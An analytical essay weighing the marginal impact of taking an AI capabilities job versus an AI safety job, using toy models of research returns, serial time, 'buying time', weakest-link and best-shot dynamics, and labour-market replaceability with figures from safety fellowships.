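Imagine a lab with 2,000 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers. It then acquires AI systems that do the work of another 100,000 researchers and can fully replace people, and it uses 5 per cent of them for safety. The totals are now 97,000 on capabilities and 5,100 on safety:

- One more human safety researcher used to increase the lab's safety effort by 1 per cent and now increases it by 0.02 per cent.
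- One more human capabilities researcher used to increase its capabilities effort by 0.05 per cent and now increases it by 0.001 per cent.

Both effects have shrunk about fiftyfold, but the ratio between them has only fallen from 20 to 19. The symmetry objection is therefore as good as it was before, although each person matters much less. But if the lab moves one percentage point of its AI systems from capabilities to safety, safety effort rises by about 20 per cent and capabilities effort falls by 1 per cent. Someone who could get the lab to do this would achieve as much for safety as a thousand new human researchers.

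Several labs hope to use AI systems to solve much of alignment. A sceptic of these plans argued that competition leads companies to assign most of their human researchers to capabilities, and will probably lead them to do the same with their AI researchers. Someone replied that a constant share might be enough. If a company keeps 5 per cent of its effort on alignment, the alignment work speeds up when the capabilities work does. This works only if the difficulty of alignment doesn't grow faster than the effort spent on it.

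When AI systems speed up AI research, a capabilities researcher's work also leads to further progress. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one more point on an index of AI capabilities has recently raised research productivity by about 9 per cent. They calculate that progress would start to accelerate by itself at 15 per cent. If AI research is at 0.6 of that threshold, each improvement eventually leads to another 0.6 times as large, then to one 0.36 times as large as the original, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original improvement. Better AI systems can help safety researchers too, so some of this extra progress may benefit safety. But a safety result doesn't usually make the next AI system a better safety researcher, so safety work gains less from this feedback.

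People also matter more if there are tasks that AI systems can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research as a set of tasks that are all needed, some of which only humans can do for now. As AI systems get through their tasks faster, the human tasks limit progress. If 1 per cent more people in each field raised safety progress by 0.3 per cent and capabilities progress by 0.1 per cent, one more safety researcher at the imaginary lab would have 60 times the effect of one more capabilities researcher.

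One forecaster rated five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on seven factors to judge which kind AI will speed up first. The ratings combined the forecaster's own judgement with that of several language models. Capabilities research averaged 6.5 out of 10 for how easily AI could speed it up, and safety research averaged 5.2, mainly because capabilities researchers can usually measure whether something worked. Safety researchers may also have to check the work of AI systems that they don't trust. So human safety researchers could remain important for longer, but capabilities research would advance faster in the meantime. A reader objected that when AI systems can do tasks lasting weeks, testing whether a new one is better will take weeks, which would slow capabilities research down.

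If AI systems do most of the work, the computing power that goes to each kind of research is a better measure of S and C than the number of people. Outsiders can't use this measure yet because, as Cunningham and colleagues found, there are no public data on what share of their research budgets labs spend on running AI systems. Labs' promises are a poor substitute for such data, since they may not last. In 2023 OpenAI announced a safety team and promised 20 per cent of its computing power for safety research, but according to Mint, the team was gone within a year.

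## Losing time against gaining progress

One more capabilities researcher makes AGI arrive sooner, which leaves everyone who works on safety a little less time. One more safety researcher doesn't change when AGI arrives, but adds to what the safety field gets done before then.

To compare the two, assume that AGI arrives once capabilities research has covered a fixed distance, and that the research moves at a speed proportional to C^m. The exponent m measures how much extra people help. If m is 1, twice as many researchers work twice as fast. If m is 0.5, they work 41 per cent faster, and if m is 0, they work no faster at all. Safety research moves at a speed proportional to S^n, so in the T years before AGI the field makes safety progress proportional to T × S^n. It follows that:

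- One more capabilities researcher cuts T, and so cuts safety progress, by the fraction m/C.
- One more safety researcher raises safety progress by the fraction n/S.

Suppose AGI is three years away, m = n = 0.5, and there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. One more capabilities researcher shortens the three years by 0.005 per cent, or about 1.3 hours, and reduces safety progress by the same percentage. One more safety researcher increases safety progress by 0.05 per cent, which is ten times as much.

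Each of the 1,000 safety researchers loses those 1.3 hours, which adds up to about eight weeks of one person's work. The new safety researcher adds three years of work, which is twenty times as much, though diminishing returns halve its value.

This is the risk-curve model again, with n in place of a and m in place of b, but it is now easier to see what could close the tenfold gap:

| n | One more safety researcher adds | One more capabilities researcher takes away |
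|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 per cent | 0.005 per cent |
| 0.5 | 0.05 per cent | 0.005 per cent |
| 0.05 | 0.005 per cent | 0.005 per cent |
| 0 | Nothing | 0.005 per cent |

If n is 0.05, doubling the number of safety researchers speeds up their research by only 3.5 per cent, and the two jobs have equal and opposite effects. The economists' figures for capabilities research suggest that m is very roughly a third. Nobody has measured n, and people who have thought hard about it disagree on its value.

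### Research that extra people can't hurry

Nate Soares argued in 2022 that the most important alignment research needs serial time, which is calendar time that extra people can't shorten. His toy example is an alignment problem that takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it forward by two years is fatal, even if that research also completes all 900 years of parallel work.

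Forty people could solve this problem in 25 years, but 4,000 couldn't solve it in 24, so the forty-first safety researcher adds nothing. With m and C as before, each capabilities researcher still takes away about 11 hours over the 26 years, so roughly 800 of them would use up the spare year. If Soares is right, premise (2) is false, but again this doesn't excuse taking a capabilities job first and doing safety work later.

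In this example, a safety researcher can still make success possible by starting one of the four serial pieces that nobody else has started. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), called this consideration "serial depth" and compared it to a skyscraper, where builders have to finish one storey before they start the next. He was least sure of this factor, because the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most. He also described an opposing effect he called nearsightedness. People who work on a distant danger may pick the wrong problem or lack tools that will exist later, so he thought that specific research done early could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done late.

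Soares's evidence comes from the history of mathematics and physics. He doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity, or Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without years of solitary work on the basic concepts. He also thinks that fields often advance when a generation grows up with a flawed framework and then replaces it. If alignment needs three such replacements, five years won't be enough, however many researchers join.

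One reader objected that theory is unusually serial, and that engineers can divide their work much more easily, as the rapid progress of technology in wartime shows. Another replied that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, since nobody knows how to solve it even in principle. People may also never need the full theory. If rough methods are good enough to align the next system, and that system helps to align the one after it, alignment could stay ahead of capabilities without a theorist like Grothendieck.

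A person can take Soares seriously without being sure of him. Someone who gives a 50 per cent chance to n = 0 and a 50 per cent chance to n = 0.5 should expect one more safety researcher to add 0.025 per cent, five times what a capabilities researcher takes away. To bring the two effects level, they would have to be 90 per cent sure that n is zero. (This assumes that the outcome is equally close in both cases.)

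### Do capabilities researchers stack any better?

In 2023 Soares wrote that he had tried several ways of getting alignment researchers to "stack", and had failed. He used the word to mean that several people who can each lead research work in the same direction, so that the job takes much less calendar time. With perfect stacking, four times as many people would finish the job in a quarter of the time.

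One reader thought nobody should have expected this. Adding people to a late software project often makes it later, and no one believes that a million people could build a nuclear power plant a thousand times faster than a thousand could. The reader said the same about designing chips, building data centres and developing unaligned AGI. Soares's failures might also reflect how hard management is, since good researchers are not usually good project managers.

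If returns diminish as sharply in capabilities research as in safety research, the tenfold gap comes back. With m and n both at 0.05, one more capabilities researcher shortens the three years by only eight minutes, which reduces safety progress by 0.0005 per cent, while one more safety researcher adds 0.005 per cent. Both effects shrink by the same proportion, so their ratio doesn't change. The gap closes only if returns diminish much more sharply in safety research than in capabilities research.

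There is a case for thinking so. Another reader of Soares's 2022 argument suggested that AGI may mostly require scaling up what already exists and trying various tweaks, which many teams can do at once, whereas alignment still needs new ideas. But a good safety idea can make other safety researchers faster. A newcomer who finds a very useful but hard-to-learn method adds more than one person's share if the method gradually spreads through the field.

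A low n also means that smaller side effects can cancel a safety researcher's contribution. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that most research that helps people direct AI systems probably also helps them build more capable ones. At n = 0.5, a safety researcher would have to advance capabilities as much as ten ordinary capabilities researchers do to cancel their own contribution. At n = 0.05, advancing capabilities as much as one of them does is enough, and at n = 0.01, a fifth as much. Soares rejects the common defence that a project produces two units of alignment progress for every unit of capabilities progress, because he thinks those two units are nearly always parallel work, while the capabilities progress uses up serial time.

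### Needing something to study

Some people defend capabilities work by saying that alignment researchers need advanced systems to study, which is partly true. One commenter gave the example of early image-recognition networks. People can't make much sense of the patterns that small networks learn from handwritten digits, but they can interpret most of the first-layer patterns in larger networks trained on photographs. Nobody could have studied those patterns until someone had built the larger networks.

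Soares imagined an unusually conscientious capabilities researcher who wants to get near AGI quickly, then stop and study it. This researcher admits that few calendar years might be left by then, but expects many researcher-years of work because the best minds would finally take the problem seriously. Soares replied that work that has to be done in sequence would still not fit into the time left. He also doubted that the world would stop, because several groups tend to make the same discovery at about the same time, companies guard their secrets badly, and excited people persuade themselves that it is fine to continue.

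The defence depends on the gap between the arrival of systems worth studying and the arrival of AGI. Suppose such systems arrive after two years and AGI after three. A capabilities researcher who speeds up everything equally shortens that one-year gap by 0.005 per cent, so safety researchers get the systems sooner but have less time with them. To lengthen the gap, the researcher has to bring the systems worth studying forward by more time than AGI. One commenter valued each doubling of a similar gap at 0.5 to 1 per cent of the future. At that rate, adding an hour to a one-year gap is worth between 1 in 1.2 million and 1 in 600,000 of the future. But another commenter asked why capabilities work by people who worry about alignment should move the start of the gap more than the end, and anyone offering this defence for a particular job needs to answer that question.

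### Buying time

If losing time does harm, a person could also do good by gaining time for everyone else. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued in 2022 that 40 to 60 per cent of alignment researchers should work on "buying time" rather than on alignment itself. Their examples include tests that lead a company to hold back a dangerous model, and papers or meetings that make researchers at the labs take the risk more seriously.

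Emrik, a commenter under their post, gave a formula for choosing between the two. Let an average safety researcher do w units of work a year, and let there be S of them and T years left. Someone who does direct work for all that time contributes wT. Someone who instead delays AGI by D years gives everyone else that time, which is worth wDS. Buying time is better if

D × S > T.

Emrik's formula counts every researcher's work equally, so with 1,000 researchers and three years left, a person would have to delay AGI by more than 26 hours. When diminishing returns reduce the value of one more researcher, the threshold drops to nT/S, which is 13 hours if n is 0.5 and 1.3 hours if n is 0.05.

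In the model, a person who stays out of a capabilities job delays AGI by 1.3 hours. At n = 0.5, ten people would have to turn down capabilities jobs to do as much good as one person who takes a safety job. But an evaluation that postpones AGI by a month does as much good as about 55 extra safety researchers. Larsen and colleagues made a rough estimate, which they were already revising, that an hour of work on gaining time yields 1.5 to 5 hours of alignment research. In the model, each hour that a capabilities researcher works takes only about three minutes from the safety field.

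In another discussion of the same proposal, someone argued that buying time must be a hundred times less efficient than safety research, because 30,000 people work on capabilities and only 300 on alignment. A defender pointed out that Emrik's formula contains no such number. The critic replied that persuading people to slow down gets harder when more people have a stake in going fast. Both were partly right. The size of the capabilities field doesn't matter once D is known, but if a person can only gain time by persuading researchers to leave one by one, each departure gains less time in a larger field.

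The attempt can also backfire. A critic of Larsen and colleagues warned that telling people how powerful and dangerous AGI will be seems mainly to make them want to help build it.

The formula treats safety researchers as interchangeable, which understates the value of time. Larsen and colleagues thought that the best alignment researchers might be 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. If ten of the 1,000 researchers are each worth 100 ordinary ones, an ordinary newcomer adds only about half as much as the average researcher, while each lost hour is also lost to the best ten. The safety job's advantage then falls from ten to about five. If talent is spread just as unevenly in capabilities research, an ordinary newcomer there also does less harm than the average researcher, and the advantage recovers.

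### Which hours go missing

When AGI arrives early, the hours of safety work lost are the last ones, which may be the most productive. If the safety field keeps growing by 21 per cent a year, it will grow from 1,000 members to nearly 1,800 in three years. With n at 0.5, the final hour is then worth 15 per cent more than the average hour, so the correction is small.

The tools could matter much more than the headcount. Larsen and colleagues thought that a year of alignment research with advanced AI assistants might be worth 5 to 10 times as much as a year without them. Suppose the assistants are available only in the last of the three years. The safety researcher's advantage then depends on which hours the capabilities researcher removes:

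| Hours removed | Advantage if assistants multiply progress by 5 | Advantage if assistants multiply progress by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| From the year with assistants | 4.7 | 4 |
| From all three years in proportion | 10 | 10 |
| From the years without assistants | 23 | 40 |

A capabilities researcher usually speeds up the assistants as well as AGI. Similarly, Larsen and colleagues noted that slowing the whole field down would give safety researchers more time and let their numbers grow, but wouldn't give them longer with the assistants. The middle row is therefore a reasonable default. The top row fits someone whose work helps a company complete a nearly finished system, and the bottom row fits someone whose work mainly makes the assistants arrive sooner.

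In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes that safety research makes moderate progress until a system capable of AGI exists, because until then researchers have to guess what it will be like. He assumes that progress is then very rapid for the first weeks or months and fast for about another year, before it slows down again. Because safety research progresses fastest just after such a system exists, the best plan in many of his scenarios is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it.

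On this view, a capabilities researcher who speeds up the early years does less harm than the simple model implies. But Bostrom recommends hurrying partly because he considers only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day, and he expects a successful superintelligence to save most of them. Someone who only wants to maximise the probability of a good outcome doesn't have that reason to hurry. The plan is also worthless without the pause. Bostrom thinks small changes in the length of the pause probably matter more than similar changes in the date AGI becomes possible, so a job-seeker who relies on his argument should ask whether the company would really stop.

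This can be a reason to work for a careful company. If the most careful lab slows down now, it may lose the lead that would have let it pause later, and the world would then have traded the most valuable time for ordinary time. To join the lab for this reason, a researcher would have to believe both that it will use its lead to pause and that its advances won't help its rivals catch up.

### Sums, best shots and weakest links

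The model adds up everyone's work, as if there were one capabilities project and one safety project. The economist Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) pointed out that contributions to a shared good can combine in other ways. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the possibilities with a city's defences. If one wall protects the city and its strength depends on everybody's work, the city's safety depends on the sum of the contributions. If attackers will come over the lowest point of the wall, it depends on the weakest link. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, it depends on the best shot.

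Imagine five labs that have put in 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60 units of work:

| Rule | Total that counts | Where one more unit helps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 400 | At any lab |
| Best shot | 100 | Only at the leading lab |
| Weakest link | 60 | Only at the last lab |

If labs could keep their discoveries secret, the arrival date of AGI would follow the best-shot rule, with the leading lab alone setting the date. A researcher at a lab far behind the leader wouldn't move the date at all, so the negligibility claim would be true of that job. But the claim would be further from the truth at the leading lab. If that lab employed 2,000 of the 10,000 capabilities researchers, one more there would bring AGI forward by 6.6 hours instead of 1.3, and the safety researcher's advantage would fall from a factor of ten to a factor of two.

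In practice, discoveries spread. Larsen and colleagues mention a trick for running parts of a network in parallel, which made Google's PaLM language model about 15 per cent faster to train. They thought Google would have missed this gain if nobody had published the trick. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds that espionage and independent discovery may prevent anyone from monopolising advanced AI. A trailing lab can also make the leader move faster by frightening it into cutting its safety tests short. For these reasons, capabilities progress probably falls somewhere between a sum and a best shot, and few people at serious competitors can assume their work makes no difference.

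In AI safety, finding a method and using it follow different rules. Finding one works as it does in capabilities research, where everyone's work can add up or one group's breakthrough can serve the whole world. But the method protects people only from the systems whose builders use it. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) points out that even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems, others could still deploy dangerous ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise notes that many risks need a coordinated response that no single actor can provide. If one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, adoption follows the weakest-link rule.

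Safety work can be worth much less if every lab has to adopt it. If five labs each have an 80 per cent chance of adopting a method, independently of one another, all five adopt it only 33 per cent of the time. With ten labs, the figure is 11 per cent. For several proposed safety measures, Larsen and colleagues put the chance that OpenAI or DeepMind would use each one at about 20 per cent if AGI came within a few years.

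The safety researcher's advantage is still ten when labs ignore two-thirds of safety results. The discount applies both to the progress a safety researcher adds and to the progress a capabilities researcher prevents by shortening the time available, since labs would have ignored the same share of those lost results. Multiplying only the safety researcher's effect by 33 per cent would wrongly reduce the ratio to about three.

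Adoption changes the ratio only if one of the two jobs affects adoption. The capabilities researcher's job probably does, because it leaves companies less time to test a method and governments less time to require it. If one per cent less time lowers both safety progress and the chance of adoption by one per cent, the capabilities researcher does twice as much harm and the safety researcher's advantage falls to five. A safety researcher can also make adoption more likely, for example by making a method so cheap that no company has a reason to refuse it. One participant in the buying-time debate thought labs would gladly use alignment methods if they could install them like any free piece of software.

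More developers also mean more weak links. In Varian's model, where some people find effort more burdensome than others do, adding people makes a system more reliable under the sum rule but less reliable under the weakest-link rule. If every lab at the frontier has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, five labs create a risk of 9.6 per cent and a sixth raises it to 11.4 per cent. If the sixth lab needed 500 capabilities researchers to reach the frontier, each is responsible for an average of 0.0036 percentage points. The two-route model leaves out this added risk, which would exist even if the new lab didn't bring AGI forward at all. The risk comes from the work of researchers who help a trailing lab catch up, the same ones the best-shot rule seemed to excuse.

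Safety might follow the best-shot rule after all if the first aligned superintelligence could protect everyone from careless developers who come later. Bostrom expects such a system to help counter new weapons and other global dangers. In that case, safety work matters most at the lab that builds it first, and a method that only that lab adopts could be enough.

The rules also affect how much people contribute. Hirshleifer showed that self-interested people undersupply a shared good least under the weakest-link rule, more under the sum rule, and most under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in experiments. People contribute more under the weakest-link rule because nobody can leave the lowest stretch of the wall to somebody else. Hirshleifer used this to explain why people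 behave so unselfishly in disasters. It is less reassuring for AI, because under the weakest-link rule the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for everyone, and that may be a company that doesn't believe in the danger.

Varian's version of the sum rule raises a different problem for safety researchers. Each party wants the system to reach a certain level of reliability and doesn't care who does the work, so when one does more, the others do less by the same amount. A lab that behaved this way would cut its own safety team whenever outsiders made progress, leaving the system no more reliable than before. Labs are unlikely to offset outside work so exactly, but someone choosing an independent safety job still has reason to prefer problems that labs wouldn't otherwise have paid to solve.

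### One success or no failures

Capabilities researchers can usually fail and try again. When a training run goes wrong, the company loses money, fixes the problem and starts another. But if an attempt to control a superhuman system goes wrong, nobody may be left to try again. One commenter on automating alignment research gave this as a reason why capabilities progress is much harder to derail permanently than alignment progress.

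This makes it likely that someone will eventually build AGI whatever one researcher does, but it doesn't determine when. Suppose a team has a 20 per cent chance each month of finding the advance it needs. It will almost certainly succeed eventually, after five months on average. A recruit who raises the monthly chance to 21 per cent hardly affects whether the team succeeds, but brings the average date forward by about a week. In the two-route model, all the harm comes from changing the date in this way, so the freedom to retry doesn't remove it.

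Capabilities research needs one success among many attempts, while safety may need every release of a dangerous system to go well. If each of 50 releases carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through all of them is about 60 per cent. A safety method that halves the risk of every release raises this to 78 per cent, so work that seems to make a small difference to one system can make a large difference over the whole series.

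The claim that alignment allows only one attempt is open to doubt, because researchers can test their methods on weaker systems, where failures are survivable. One of Soares's critics expected AI to improve gradually enough for this to work, and argued that people reason so badly without feedback that they will have to experiment anyway. In one of Bostrom's models, a system goes through repeated safety tests, and its chance of failing each test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe. Leaving aside any improvement between tests, a system with an 80 per cent risk passes three in a row less than 1 per cent of the time. A system with a 20 per cent risk passes all three about half the time, and one with a 10 per cent risk does so 73 per cent of the time. Such tests catch the most dangerous systems but do little to distinguish between those that are less risky but still dangerous. Bostrom adds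 that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to delay when a system fails.

Retrying on weak systems also helps only if what people learn carries over to strong ones. If it does, safety research is more like ordinary engineering, where many people can test many ideas at once. In that case, n is probably well above the break-even figure of 0.05. If new dangers appear only in systems that can already defeat their overseers, people may draw the wrong lesson from earlier successes.

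Safety work could even use up the retries. *AI Safety* (2024) compares some safety measures to the chalk that helps a climber grip the rock. If she is bound to fall eventually, chalk lets her climb higher first, so the fall is worse. A measure that prevents small failures in today's systems could similarly postpone the first serious failure until the systems are much more powerful. The argument assumes that this failure is certain and that the measure only delays it. A measure that gives some chance of avoiding the failure, or time to develop better safeguards, may be well worth having. But a safety researcher who hides a model's bad behaviour without finding out what causes it may only be postponing a worse failure.

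## Whether someone else would have done the work

The calculations so far assume that when a researcher turns down a job, the number of capabilities researchers falls from 10,000 to 9,999. But labs have other applicants. If the lab hires the next one, there are still 10,000 researchers and AGI arrives at about the same time. Many people who take these jobs say that if they didn't, someone else would.

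The claim that someone else would have done the same work is about replaceability, and it is different from the negligibility claim. A surgeon who saves a hundred lives contributes a great deal, but if an equally good surgeon would otherwise have had the post, nearly all those patients would have lived anyway. Correcting the only map of a remote footpath is a very small contribution, but perhaps nobody else would ever have made it. A capabilities researcher can therefore accept that small contributions count and still believe that their own job does no harm, because someone else would have done it. Safety jobs have other applicants too, so the symmetry objection then takes a new form.

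80,000 Hours, the career-advice organisation that publishes *Should you work at a frontier AI company*, did much to spread the surgeon argument and later regretted how it had done so. Its 2015 article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* describes people who used the argument to ignore the harm of a job, and others who used it to ignore the good they could do at a nonprofit. The article rejects both uses because replaceability shows that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, and "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". 80,000 Hours admitted that it had sometimes suggested that a job's direct impact is typically near zero, and had used this to partly defend potentially harmful jobs. It apologised, partly because it feared it had put people off working at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself.

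### Where the next candidate goes

A person's net contribution in a job is what they produce, minus what the next candidate would have produced there, plus what that candidate produces elsewhere.

Suppose a recruit does one unit of capabilities work a year, and the next candidate would have done 0.9 in the same job. If the next candidate leaves AI to write tax software instead, the recruit's net contribution is 0.1. If the next candidate does 0.9 units at a rival lab, or if the lab would otherwise have left the post empty, the recruit's net contribution is 1. People who say that someone else would take the job are usually thinking only of the first case.

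A safety researcher may also do no good overall if the person they displace goes into capabilities work. With ten times as many capabilities researchers as safety researchers, a unit of capabilities work undoes about a tenth of a unit of safety work. If a safety recruit displaces someone 90 per cent as good, who then takes a capabilities job, the recruit's net contribution is 1 − 0.9 − 0.09, or 0.01. By the same arithmetic, a capabilities recruit does good if the person they displace goes into safety. That seems less likely, since someone rejected by one AI lab will usually apply to another.

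The displaced candidate may also displace somebody. Imagine a field with three posts and four candidates, who would produce 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 units in any of the posts. The field produces 2.4 units without the best candidate and 2.7 with them, because everyone else moves down one place and the weakest candidate leaves the field. The best candidate therefore adds 0.3 units, although they are only 0.1 better than the next person in line for their post.

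A person's net contribution can also be negative. If a safety group hires someone over a better candidate, it gets less done than if that person had not applied. For the same reason, a bad hire on a capabilities team slightly slows AI progress.

### How many jobs one more applicant creates

Nobody can follow every displaced candidate through the labour market, but economists have a way of estimating the average result. When one more person offers to work in a field, pay falls very slightly. Employers respond by hiring a few more people, and some of the people who would have worked in the field go elsewhere. Let e_D be the percentage by which employers increase hiring when pay falls by one per cent, and e_S the percentage by which the number of willing workers shrinks. Pay has to fall until the extra hires and the departures together make room for the newcomer, so employment in the field rises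 by

e_D / (e_D + e_S).

If e_D is 1 and e_S is 3, the newcomer adds a quarter of a job. In a field of 10,000 people, pay falls by only 0.0025 per cent, which no employer would notice. The quarter is an average, like the one chicken per purchase in Kagan's example. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* gives the example of a newcomer who lowers the hourly wage from $15.01 to $15.00. If that drop has an even chance of getting one more person hired, the newcomer adds half a job on average.

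The same article estimates that a newcomer adds less than half a job in banking or consulting, where people with transferable skills readily move to other industries. For charities, it estimates perhaps 0.5 to 1 job, because people who want to work for a charity don't leave when pay falls a little. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours gave a general range of 0.2 to 0.8 in a comment.

He was replying to Kuhn, who argued in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that some employers fall outside this range because they hire everyone good enough, however many that is. Kuhn's example was the trading firm Jane Street, which he said grew as fast as it could find people who could do the work. For such a firm e_D is very large, and each newcomer adds close to one job. Another commenter, Paul, doubted this because the firm must have set its hiring standard somehow. If more good people enter the industry,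 each hire becomes less valuable and the firm will gradually raise its standard, so over time a newcomer adds less than one job.

At the other extreme, a safety group with a grant for exactly six posts hires six people whatever the pay, so e_D is zero and one more applicant adds no jobs. The economics article compares this to barristers in Britain, who compete for a nearly fixed number of training places. One more applicant also adds no jobs when something keeps pay above the level at which everyone who wants a job can find one.

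The formula counts people and ignores differences in ability. To include them, suppose again that the newcomer produces 1 unit and that anyone they squeeze out of the field would have produced 0.9. The newcomer's net contribution is then

1 − 0.9 × (1 − number of jobs added),

which is 0.1 if they add no jobs, 0.55 if they add half a job and 1 if they add a whole one. The table applies this to both fields, starting from a safety researcher whose gross effect is ten times a capabilities researcher's. Each entry shows how many times larger the safety recruit's net benefit is than the capabilities recruit's net harm.

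| | Capabilities recruit adds 0 jobs | Adds 0.5 | Adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety recruit adds 0 jobs | 10 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Safety recruit adds 0.5 | 55 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Safety recruit adds 1 | 100 | 18 | 10 |

People who say that someone else will build AI anyway, and who plan to work on safety later, tend to assume the bottom left corner, where labs have a fixed number of posts and safety groups can't find enough people. In the top right corner, labs hire everyone good enough and safety groups have a fixed number of posts. The safety job is then the more replaceable one, and its tenfold advantage disappears. If the advantage was only twofold to begin with, as it is on the narrowest count of frontier researchers, the capabilities job does five times as much harm as the safety job does good.

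### Queues for safety jobs

Newcomers to safety research face a lot of competition. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for the programme's summer 2026 fellowships and 126 received offers, a rate of 5.7 per cent. MATS put another 63 people, each ranked by at least one mentor, on a waiting list. If someone had turned down an offer, the programme would probably have lost very little, since it had one person in reserve for every two offers. Pivotal Research, which runs a similar fellowship, puts its acceptance rate at around 3 per cent and the range for comparable programmes at 1 to 5 per cent.

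Jobs after the fellowships also seem to draw many applicants. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, complained that each new role on the 80,000 Hours job board seems to attract hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials. He suggested that organisations may already have the talent they need. He based this on his impressions and on what other job-seekers had told him.

But a long queue of applicants doesn't prove that the number of posts is fixed. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. Like Jane Street, a programme with empty places can take one more applicant who meets its standard without turning anyone else away. The review also describes openings in operations and field-building that draw hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet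 the employer's expectations.

In late 2025, MATS held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders, which help explain why safety organisations have many applicants but also unfilled positions. These organisations lack senior researchers who can supervise junior ones, so even organisations with money to spend hire only people who need little supervision. Headcount limits also stopped some larger organisations from growing when they otherwise could have. The interviews give only impressions, and MATS has an interest in the question because it trains researchers.

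If supervision is scarce, junior and senior safety researchers are in different labour markets. The economics article makes this distinction for British doctors. One more applicant to medical school adds no doctors, since the number of places is fixed, but a qualified doctor who decides to practise adds about half a post or slightly more. Likewise, a junior safety researcher may add almost no jobs, while a senior one who can supervise others may add more than one. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, so an extra mentor makes room for roughly 1.2 fellows. People who start organisations also create posts, and according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a tenth of MATS's alumni from before 2025 have done so.

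Large companies may have more room for junior people. Anthropic says that over 40 per cent of fellows in earlier cohorts of its safety fellowship received a full-time offer. The rate would probably be lower if the company had only a few fixed vacancies, though it might have planned for that many hires in advance.

### Are labs short of people?

*Should you work at a frontier AI company* disputes the claim that the harm of capabilities work doesn't matter because someone else would do it anyway. It argues that the high salaries and fast hiring at frontier AI companies suggest a shortage of talent, and that these companies get more work done when more talent is available.

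Fast hiring is better evidence than high pay that a recruit adds to the work done instead of taking someone else's place. A company whose staff doubles in a year doesn't have a fixed number of posts. High pay is harder to interpret, because a company may pay well to keep its staff and still have plenty of applicants. It may also have too few people who can lead a training run and too many who would like to help. In that case, a recruit to an ordinary research post might add half a job's worth of work, and an experienced one nearly a whole job's worth. A shortage of computing power could lower both figures.

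On this evidence, the top right corner of the table fits a junior person better than the bottom left does. A newcomer who has both an offer from a growing lab and a place on a safety fellowship would probably be easier to replace in the fellowship.

That lends some support to the commenter who advised most junior people to work on capabilities first because safety mentors are scarce. Suppose a year as a junior safety researcher is worth 0.1 units, because someone nearly as good would have had the place, and a year as a senior one is worth 1. A year in a capabilities job that adds a whole post does 0.1 units of harm, so choosing it over the junior safety year loses 0.2 units. To make up for that loss, it has to make the person a senior safety researcher about three months sooner than a year in safety would have. If a safety researcher did only twice as much good as a capabilities researcher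 does harm, instead of ten times as much, the capabilities year would have to save about eight months.

How much time capabilities work saves someone preparing for a senior safety role depends on the role. The MATS interviewees said that building safety measures into a lab's products takes senior software engineering skills, which people usually develop over years in industry. An engineer can learn many of those skills at a company that doesn't train frontier models. Research leads need good judgement about which problems to work on, and there is less reason to think people learn this faster outside safety research.

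### How much better is the person who gets the offer?

*Should you work at a frontier AI company* also argues that a job offer is a reason to believe the applicant will do the work better than the next candidate. If the work is harmful, doing it better makes things worse. An offer of a safety job is an equally good reason to believe the applicant will do the work better.

How much better someone with an offer would perform than the next candidate depends on how many people apply and how well employers can judge them. If applicants' scores follow a bell curve, the MATS figures imply that the average person with an offer scores about 0.43 standard deviations above the cutoff, which is roughly where the next candidate would score. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that even the best assessments correlate only moderately with job performance. With a correlation of 0.5, the average person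 with an offer would outperform the next candidate by about 0.2 standard deviations. If one standard deviation is worth half of an average researcher's output, the difference is about a tenth of that output.

For jobs with thousands of roughly similar applicants, "someone else would do it almost as well" is often true. It is least likely to be true at the frontier. People who try to persuade capabilities researchers to quit often argue that few researchers really advance the frontier, and that the best candidate for such a role may be far better than the second-best. When a sceptic asked what would stop a company from hiring one of the many people who want jobs in technology, the reply was that a new hire takes time to become as useful as the researcher who left. If a job stays empty for three months and the replacement works at half speed for the next six, the company loses six months of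 work, even if the two people are equally talented. If AGI is three years away, that is a sixth of the work the researcher would have done by then. Someone who never joins causes less disruption, since the company can make its next offer within days.

The comparison with the next candidate also gives 307th's argument its best case. 307th wanted people who worry about the risk to be the ones building AI. Imagine a worried researcher who spends 5 per cent of their time on safety and the rest on capabilities, and an equally able candidate who would spend all of it on capabilities. Capabilities work again counts for a tenth as much as safety work:

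| Jobs the worried researcher adds | Safety work | Harm from extra capabilities work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.05 | +0.005 (slightly less work than the other candidate) | +0.055 |
| 0.5 | +0.05 | −0.045 | +0.005 |
| 1 | +0.05 | −0.095 | −0.045 |

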